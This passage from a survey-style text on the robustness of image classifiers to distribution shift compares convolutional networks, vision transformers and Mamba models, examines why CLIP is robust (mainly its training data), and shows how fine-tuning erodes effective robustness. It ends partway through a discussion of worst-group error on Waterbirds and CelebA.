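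The study compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Both models learned only from ImageNet, in 100 passes through the data, and both reached about 77% accuracy on ordinary test images. The study then tested them on three other image collections. ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected for being hard to classify. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Its score is a model's error relative to that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted to keep the outlines of objects but remove their texture.

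| Network and training method | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual method | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's method | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best method found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The transformer and the ResNet have almost equal ordinary accuracy, so their differences under shift are differences in effective robustness. Training method accounted for part of the transformer's lead, but after Bai and colleagues searched for the method that best suited the ResNet, the transformer still led by about 6 points on ImageNet-A and 2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

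Two further tests suggested that architecture explained the difference in robustness. In the first, the team used distillation to train a ResNet-50 to reproduce the outputs of DeiT-S. The ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S's ordinary accuracy but scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. In the second, they combined a small ResNet and a small transformer into a hybrid of about the same size. It was more robust than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet but less robust than DeiT-S. The team concluded that self-attention was the main reason for the transformer's greater robustness.

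ImageNet-A exaggerates the transformers' advantage, though. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. After 300 passes through the training data, Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and about the same ordinary accuracy. The transformer led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and still led by 3.2 points on Stylized-ImageNet.

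A more basic problem is that the two networks differ in much more than self-attention. The transformer also cuts its input into large patches, uses information from the whole image in every layer and has fewer small processing steps between the main ones. The hybrid had several of these features at once, so its results could not show which of them mattered.

### Convolutional networks with borrowed parts

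Two members of the same team helped to answer that question a year later. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, took four variants of the ResNet and added features of the transformer one at a time, but never self-attention. They trained every network by DeiT-S's standard method for 300 passes and kept the amount of computation per image about the same. Three changes helped:

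- The network's first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, instead of sliding overlapping filters across it.
- The later filters are 7 or 11 pixels wide instead of 3, measured on the network's internal maps.
- Each block of layers has one activation step (a simple nonlinear function) and one normalization step (which rescales the numbers) instead of three of each.

Cutting the image into patches had a large effect by itself. In one variant, it raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%. Because one accuracy rose while the other fell, the network moved off the trend line, which few of the architectural changes in earlier experiments had achieved. Wang and colleagues found that shrinking the image more gently, with several small convolutions, gave better ordinary accuracy but helped less on most of the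 shifted tests.

With all three changes, each of the four variants beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests: ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions). The best variant scored 48.7% on ImageNet-R and 35.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 41.9% and 29.1% for DeiT-S. Its accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower, at 79.2% against 79.8%.

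This shows that a network can have the transformer's robustness without self-attention, but not that convolutional networks are better. The team searched many convolutional designs for the best one and did no such search for the transformer. The placement of the remaining steps also mattered a great deal. Leaving the activation in the wrong place cut one variant's ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%. The team matched the networks on computation rather than parameters, and did not use ImageNet-A, one of the tests on which the transformer had done best.

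Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argued against equalizing the training, because a method that suits one architecture can limit another's performance, and someone choosing a network wants to know how well each can perform. They also doubted that the number of parameters is a fair measure of size, since two transformers with about 305 million parameters each can differ fourfold in computation, depending only on how finely they divide the image.

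They therefore took published networks that were all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, though each was trained by its own method. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, BiT is a modified ResNet, and Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
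|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 88 million | 85.5% | 75.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 87 million | 84.7% | 74.7% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 196 million | 86.3% | 76.8% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 195 million | 85.8% | 76.7% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| BiT-R50x3 | convolutional | 217 million | 77.9% | 66.4% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
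| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86 million | 78.0% | 66.3% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Pinto and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Their figures also help to reconcile this dispute with the earlier finding that architecture rarely moves a model off the line. On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs, the formula that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 predicts the accuracy of all 13 networks in the study to within two points, whatever their type. On sketches, the last two networks in the table differ by 15 points despite having the same ordinary accuracy, and the convolutional one does better. Architecture and training method seem to matter little when the new images are ordinary photographs, and more when the style of the images changes.

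The training methods of published networks differ in many ways at once, so the causes of these 15 points remain unknown. Even details of image preparation can affect accuracy more than architecture does. When Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images differently, the accuracy of one BiT network on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%. This increase exceeds the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S in the study by Bai and colleagues.

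### Rankings that change with the severity of the shift

These tests give each network one score per collection, but snow or fog can be light or heavy. *CNS-Bench*, the 2025 test with gradually altered images, was designed to measure the effect of this severity. It uses an image generator to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts, six of them kinds of bad weather and the rest styles such as tattoo or pencil sketch. Each shift has a learned adjustment to the generator's parameters. The adjustment for snow, for example, adds snow to a picture, and multiplying it by a larger number adds more. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the right object, leaving about 192,000 pictures.

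For some shifts, the ranking of the architectures changed with severity. In the painting style, an early type of vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low setting but worse at a high one. As snow increased, the networks misclassified gradually more pictures, whereas in the cartoon style most failures came at about the same setting. One possible reason is that "comic book" is an ImageNet class, so once the style is strong enough, the networks classify a cartoon dog as a comic book instead of a dog.

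The overall ranking depends on the measure. The main one in *CNS-Bench* compares how much a network's error E grows as the severity s increases with how much AlexNet's error grows:

relative error = Σ_s (E_s − E_0) / Σ_s (E_s,AlexNet − E_0,AlexNet)

The benchmark averages this over the 14 shifts. The other measure leaves out the subtraction, so it reflects how many mistakes the network makes in total.

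| Network | Type | Growth in error (AlexNet = 1) | Error (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | state-space | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| DeiT3-B | transformer, newer training method | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, older training method | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The state-space model is the most robust by the first measure, followed by the newer transformer. ConvNeXt makes the fewest mistakes by the second measure. The difference between ConvNeXt and the transformer is small in practice. Averaged over all shifts, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 93% on unaltered pictures to 79% at the highest severity, and DeiT3-B's fell from 91% to 79%.

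The two transformers in the table have almost the same architecture and learned from the same images, yet their scores are nearly as far apart as the best and worst in the table. Other pre-training methods made a similar difference. When a transformer of this design was pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, its growth in error was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the method. A comparison of architectures that doesn't hold the training method constant can therefore measure mostly the effect of training.

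Larger models were more robust in this benchmark, but not after the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy. For DeiT3, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy under shift was then −0.36. Five sizes of DeiT3 are too few to show that larger size reduces robustness, but there is no evidence here that it helps beyond raising ordinary accuracy.

### Visual Mamba models

VMamba belongs to a group of networks built on Mamba, a state-space model. For each patch of an image in turn, it updates its running summary h:

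h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

where x_t is the current patch, y_t is the output, and A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the content of the patch. The cost of this grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas the cost of self-attention grows with its square. The running summary has a fixed size, though, so it may lose details that self-attention could still look up.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, made this idea precise using matrix rank, the number of independent patterns a matrix contains. Self-attention and Mamba both amount to multiplying the sequence of patches by a matrix that determines how much each patch draws on the others. In a typical network, self-attention can reach the full rank of 256 for blocks of this matrix that connect distant parts of the sequence. Linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, can reach at most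 64, and Mamba's limit lies in between. The team therefore expected self-attention to do best and linear attention worst.

A Mamba network with 88 million parameters and a transformer with 85 million were trained on the same images, by the same method and without labels. This is one of the closest matches in the literature, and the two models had nearly equal ordinary accuracy (78.1% and 78.2%). They tied at 66.6% on ImageNet-V2. Mamba did better on sketches (27.6% to 25.5%), and the transformer did better on ImageNet-A (15.4% to 14.2%) and on the renditions in ImageNet-R (38.0% to 33.1%).

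These results do not support the ranking in *CNS-Bench*, which placed the state-space model above both transformers. However, the two studies used different networks and different tests. VMamba combines Mamba with convolutions and was trained on labelled images. The results of Yang and colleagues also do not fully support the theory, which predicts that Mamba would not do best on sketches. Linear attention did do worst on every test, but its ordinary accuracy was also about 3.5 points lower, which would partly explain its poor results.

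### Shape and texture

One proposed reason for the difference between architectures is that convolutional networks rely on texture, such as fur or bark, while people recognise objects mainly by shape. Their small filters are well suited to detecting texture, which often changes when a photograph becomes a drawing. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that this reliance comes from the architecture and that neither more data nor augmentation will remove it.

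The usual test combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and counts how often a network names the object with that outline. Pinto and colleagues found that neither architecture did consistently better. The largest plain vision transformer named the outlined object in 47% of cases, well ahead of the rest. But the smaller one did so in 31%, the same as ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-B had the lowest score of the 13 networks, at 27%.

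A test with changed backgrounds gave a similar result. Replacing a photograph's background with one from a different class, instead of another from the same class, lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, by 4.3 and 4.5 points for the similarly sized transformers, and by 7.0 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 of the BiT type.

In another experiment, each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a small photograph, and either was enough to give the right answer. After training, almost every network was still nearly 100% correct when the photographs were randomized, but accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were randomized. Both kinds of network had learned to use the digit, the simpler clue, and ignore the photograph, even though the transformers' self-attention could take in both at once.

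The matched experiments give some support to Kayyam's emphasis on architecture. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the best augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by only 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues raised their networks' accuracy on it by 7 to 9 points without changing the training images, by using larger patches and filters and fewer activation and normalization steps. Those networks were still convolutional, so convolutional networks differ in how strongly they rely on texture. The reliance remained considerable, though, as even the best of these networks classified only a fifth of the repainted images correctly.

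A network can also do well on ImageNet without learning how the parts of an object fit together. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position vectors from a transformer, leaving it with an unordered collection of patches, its accuracy with a few labelled examples per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. The outline test doesn't show whether a network has learned how parts fit together either, because it measures the network's preference for shape over texture, not how well it perceives shape.

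*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced a stricter test for 86 convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks. Each pair of images contains the same patches, arranged to show two different objects, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both. A network that ignored the arrangement could not tell the two images apart. Most earlier tests also left out shading and inner contours, which convey shape along with outlines. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) includes these cues by using 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many angles.

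Training may also do more for shape perception than Kayyam allows. Kayyam calls for new architectures that combine information from across the whole image. But *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which simple networks learned to join edge fragments into outlines without feedback from later layers to earlier ones. The networks did best after training on gently curved lines, which people also detect most easily.

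## CLIP and the source of its robustness

Changing the architecture of an image classifier gave modest gains in effective robustness at best. A much larger gain came in 2021 from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its training objective and its use of language, so researchers had to work out which of these caused the gain. Most of the evidence points to the data. It also suggests that CLIP recognised drawings so well largely because its training data included many drawings.

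### How CLIP learns from captions

An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used text from the web instead. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for images whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

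CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder, which is either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoders process a batch of 32,768 images and their captions.
2. The program computes the similarity of every image vector to every caption vector, which gives about 1.07 billion similarities.
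3. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others.

The quantity that training minimizes for image i is

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is close to zero when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to any other in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. This is called contrastive training. The team had first tried to make a network predict the words of each caption, but matching whole captions to images was about twelve times as efficient.

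The finished model can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For ImageNet, the text encoder processes a description of each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description is most similar to the image. The best CLIP model matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 76%, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that the ResNet learned from.

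Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on seven datasets that differ from ImageNet, including sketches, video frames and household objects seen from odd angles. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these datasets was up to 75% smaller for CLIP than for standard models. Even on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, CLIP lost about 6 percentage points, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

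### Separating the candidate causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined the possible causes one at a time. They could rule out several fairly quickly:

- Size and architecture did not explain the result. OpenAI had trained five ResNets and three vision transformers, whose computing needs differed by a factor of nearly 100, and the robustness did not depend on which one was used.
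- The amount of data did not explain it either. In earlier experiments, training on a random fraction of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left models on the same trend line.
- Contrastive training was not enough by itself. Models that learned in this way from ImageNet's images had little or no effective robustness.
- The wording of the class descriptions made no real difference. The team tried more than a hundred variations, some with random words added. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect.

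Isolating the effect of language was harder, because it required the same images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs originally came from Flickr, so the team looked up their titles, descriptions and tags. They used this text to build ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 photographs, 94% of which have text that names the object's class. The team trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels. Under most shifts, the two followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

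These models were weak, with the one trained on full captions reaching only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of language that appears with far more text. A second experiment reduces this worry because it used 15 million captioned Flickr images from YFCC, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues first trained a vision transformer on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for about 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the transformer on those. Without a language model, it reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

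Captions seem to have helped mainly by making it possible to train on images that nobody had labelled, which leaves the kinds of images in the training set as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. However, Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness against ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues later showed that using this baseline overstates the effective robustness of models trained on YFCC. Changing the data may therefore help less than it first appeared to. This problem does not affect the comparisons between training with and without language, because both models in each comparison learned from the same images.

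### When a second source of data does not help

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether combining several sources of images makes CLIP more robust than using one. They used six sources of captioned images, each with 5 to 15 million pairs: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the photo agency Shutterstock and two general collections from the web. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each source.

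No source was best for every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects at odd angles. On ImageNet-V2 all six sources produced the same trend.

The team then mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, one of the general web collections. The resulting models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs produced almost the same trend line as training on the mixture of 15 million. When the team changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's trend to the other's.

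Combining the two sources doubled the data to 30 million pairs, but the resulting model's effective robustness fell between the levels reached with each source alone. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same intermediate result. A developer might still prefer the combined data, because more data usually raises accuracy.

### Were the drawings still unfamiliar?

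Sketches are a shift for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. They may not have been a shift for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where sketches also appear. CLIP may even have trained on the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test collections for such duplicates. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, and could attribute a gain in accuracy of at most 0.6 points to it.

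A training image can also help CLIP classify a test image without being an exact duplicate of it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied this with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had nothing similar in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy.

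The team then made LAION as dissimilar to the test sketches as ImageNet is. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the removal. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's lead.

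This procedure left many drawings in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), the same five researchers and two colleagues set out to remove all drawings. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection, and kept only images that the classifiers could place with about 98% precision, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Using the same method, they found that at least 6.4% of the images left after a combined version of the 2023 procedure were renditions.

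They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

All three models were trained on the same number of images and did about equally well on photographs, but the one trained only on photographs was little more than half as accurate as the other two on renditions. The gap widened after the team removed misplaced images from the tests. It stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close it.

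CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore came largely from having seen drawings in training. Photographs also helped, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On shifted photographs, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on the full range of web images. This may be because the web also contains many photographs like the ones in those tests. That is harder to check, because a classifier can separate drawings from photographs more easily than ordinary viewpoints from odd ones.

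Radford and colleagues had already reported that CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a simple linear classifier that works directly on the pixels. They found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data, which came from the web. They concluded that CLIP's training is an attempt to avoid the problem of shifts rather than solve it, by using so much varied data that hardly any input is new.

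### Noise, blur and other artificial corruptions

If familiarity explains CLIP's results, CLIP should do less well on changes that are rare on the web. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP with standard classifiers of the same architecture on the digitally corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. CLIP was less accurate than its counterpart in every case, and the team called this a significant drop in robustness.

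However, CLIP also starts from a lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. One way to account for this is to compare what fraction of each model's odds of a correct answer remains after the shift. The accuracies below come from Wang and colleagues, and the odds are calculated from them.

| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP with ResNet-50 | Odds left, standard | Odds left, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
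| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | | |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 53% | 75% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% | 9% | 37% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 26.7% | 20% | 24% |

On sketches, CLIP keeps four times as large a share of its odds as the standard network, but on corrupted photographs the two shares are nearly equal. CLIP therefore loses nearly all of its advantage on corruptions, though it is not noticeably less robust than the standard network once its lower starting point is taken into account. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained few corrupted images. This fits the results on drawings, but they did not test it by training a model with corrupted images.

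### Can architecture outweigh data?

In January 2026, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues challenged the view that training data determines CLIP's robustness. Their paper, *CLIMP*, replaced both of CLIP's encoders with state-space models, using VMamba for images and one of two Mamba language models for text. On ImageNet-O, one of five shifted tests, the two versions scored 49.8% and 48.1%. A CLIP transformer trained on LAION-2B scored 42.3%, although LAION-2B is 167 times as large as the collection of 12 million captioned images used for CLIMP. The team took this as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh the scale of the data.

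The factor of 167 leaves out part of CLIMP's training. Its image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and its text encoder, which has more than a billion parameters, had already been trained on other text. The comparison with LAION-2B also covers only ImageNet-O. On the other four tests, Wang and colleagues report higher scores for an OpenAI CLIP transformer of about the same size. It scored 77.8% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 48.5% on sketches, whereas CLIMP with the Mamba-2 text encoder scored 46.6% and 27.0%.

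The comparison with transformers trained on the same 12 million images is fairer, because their image encoders had also started from ImageNet training. The better version of CLIMP averaged 35.2% over the five tests, and the best transformer averaged 33.2%. Most of this lead comes from ImageNet-O, where CLIMP led by 8 points. Its lead on the other four tests averaged half a point. CLIMP was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, by 2.8 points in the Mamba-2 version, so a lead of this size under shift is not evidence of effective robustness.

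It is also unclear whether the image encoder was responsible, because the transformers used a different language model, LLaMA, as their text encoder. When Shabtay and colleagues gave VMamba the same LLaMA encoder, its average accuracy on 28 classification tests fell from 29.6% to 26.1%, below the best transformer's 27.3%. CLIMP shows that a state-space model can compete with a transformer on equal data, but its evidence against the importance of data comes from a single test.

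### How fine-tuning erodes the advantage

Zero-shot CLIP is often less accurate than a model trained for a particular task, so developers have reason to train it further. Radford and colleagues tried the mildest form of this, leaving CLIP's image encoder frozen (unchanged) and training only a linear classifier on its outputs with ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness. Accuracy improved on ImageNet-V2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches.

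The encoder had not changed, so its output still held the same information about drawings. The new classifier must have used that information differently. One likely explanation is that it relied on details that go with the right answer in ImageNet's photographs but not elsewhere, like the spurious features in earlier examples. Radford and colleagues raised this possibility but said they had no confident answer. They did find that the loss of robustness grew with the amount of ImageNet data. A classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and was less robust, though still more robust than one trained on the full dataset.

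In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet or larger labelled datasets, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the new data. It rose until the middle of fine-tuning, then declined, usually to zero by the end. Networks that started from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any point. The pattern was the same whether the team trained the whole network or only its last layer.

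Accuracy under shift kept rising while effective robustness fell. Suppose again that a shift cuts ordinary models' odds of a correct answer to a third. A partly fine-tuned model with 75% ordinary accuracy and 60% under shift is 10 points above the trend, which predicts 50%. If further training raises the two figures to 90% and 75%, the model has gained 15 points on both tests but is now on the trend. For these models, finishing fine-tuning still gave higher accuracy on the new images. In the experiment with CLIP's frozen encoder, by contrast, average accuracy under shift fell.

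At their peak, the pre-trained models also correctly classified about 10% of the images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. This suggests that pre-training had given them information that the standard models lacked, and that fine-tuning made them behave more like those models.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping this advantage, but none combined high effective robustness with high ordinary accuracy. They point to later work by Wortsman and colleagues, who had more success with CLIP by averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. The averaged model can be more accurate both on ordinary images and under shift.

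### Which property of the pre-training data matters

One of the models Andreassen and colleagues tested was trained on labelled images from Google's JFT collection, without captions. Without fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, which is further evidence that language was not the cause of CLIP's robustness. They also found that effective robustness during fine-tuning was higher when the pre-training dataset was larger and more varied and contained more difficult examples.

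In 2023 Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tried to separate these properties and got a different answer. They used the photographs from automatic wildlife cameras on which Miller and colleagues had found that pre-training moves models to a better trend line. The task was to identify 182 species, and the shifted images came from cameras that were not in the training data. The team changed one property of the pre-training data at a time:

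- With fewer pre-training images, robustness after fine-tuning fell. Still, 25,000 images gave a clear benefit, while 5,000 gave almost none.
- With a fixed number of images, it made no difference whether there were four times as many classes or four times as many images in each class.
- Pre-training on ImageNet's objects worked as well as pre-training on its animals, even though the task was to recognise animals.
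- Drawing each broad class from a third as many narrower ones, for example from fewer breeds of dog, had no effect.
- Artificial fractal patterns helped much less than photographs, even when there were about ten times as many of them.

Quantity therefore mattered most in this experiment, and most kinds of variety hardly mattered. Fang and colleagues found that quantity had no effect on robustness, but their evidence came from changing the amount of data from a single source, with no separate fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of data in an earlier round of training and kept the wildlife photographs for fine-tuning the same. Ramanujan and colleagues also stayed mostly within natural photographs, whereas the large effects in the CLIP experiments came from adding or removing a whole kind of image. The poor result with fractals suggests that the kind of image matters here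 too.

The conclusion may also apply only to certain shifts. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million images, fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, so on this task even adding data seems to stop helping at some point. On other tasks, such as classifying satellite images, pre-training does not make a fine-tuned model more robust, and Ramanujan and colleagues could not say what distinguishes these tasks from the ones where it does.

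## Waterbirds and CelebA: when larger models do worse on rare groups

Most of the results so far are averages over a whole test set, which can hide the fact that a model usually fails on one kind of input. Two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, make such failures easy to measure because researchers know which group each image belongs to. In 2020, researchers found that larger models made fewer mistakes on average on both datasets but more on the rarest group. Later experiments with a different training method did not show larger models doing worse on the rarest group.

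### Groups and worst-group error

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background is a spurious feature.

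CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. A model has to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because very few of the blond people in the training set are men. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the size of each group:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
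| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | women, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | men, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | blond women | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 1% |

The worst-group error is the error rate on whichever group the model handles worst:

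worst-group error = max_g P(wrong answer | group g)

Worst-group error is also the highest average error that a change in the mix of groups could cause. If a model were used where every image showed a waterbird on land, its average error would equal its error on that group.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training images, so rare groups have little influence. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in this way until it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On new images, its average error was 2.7% on Waterbirds and 5.2% on CelebA, but its error on the worst group was 40.0% and 58.9%, respectively.

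A common remedy is to give images from rare groups more weight. The reweighted training objective is

L = (1/n) Σ_i loss_i / p_i

where n is the number of training images and p_i is the share of them that belong to the same group as image i. Each group then contributes equally. On CelebA, a mistake on a blond man counts about 52 times as much as a mistake on a woman who is not blond. The developer needs to know the groups during training, but the finished model works without them.

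### Reweighted models of different sizes

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes with this reweighted objective in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. For CelebA, they used a small ResNet and increased its width, which sets the number of filters per layer, from 1 to 96.

The Waterbirds experiment used a frozen ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, to process each image. The ResNet's output went into a simplified network like the one Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed, in which training adjusts only the final layer. The number of units with fixed random weights, called random features, ranged from 1 to 10,000.

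| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet of width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | ResNets wide enough to fit all training images | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | enough random features to fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the large ones. The wide ResNets did worst on blond men. They classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified more than half of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorization, meaning that the model fits an example using details that do not help with any other example.

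The small models show that a network can learn a rule that works for all four groups. A large network could in principle learn the same rule and memorize the few training images that the rule gets wrong. The question is why training leads to a different solution.

### Why large models memorized the rare examples

To answer this, Sagawa and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The two agree in 2,700 examples, the majority, and disagree in 300, the minority. A model sees 200 numbers per example:

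100 core numbers: y + noise with variance 100

100 spurious numbers: a + noise with variance 1

Random-feature models trained on this data behaved like those trained on photographs. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the examples. Very large models levelled off at about 55%.

A model can fit every example in two simple ways. One is to rely on the spurious numbers, whose average is almost always close to a. This gives the right answer for nearly the whole majority and leaves about 300 minority examples to memorize.

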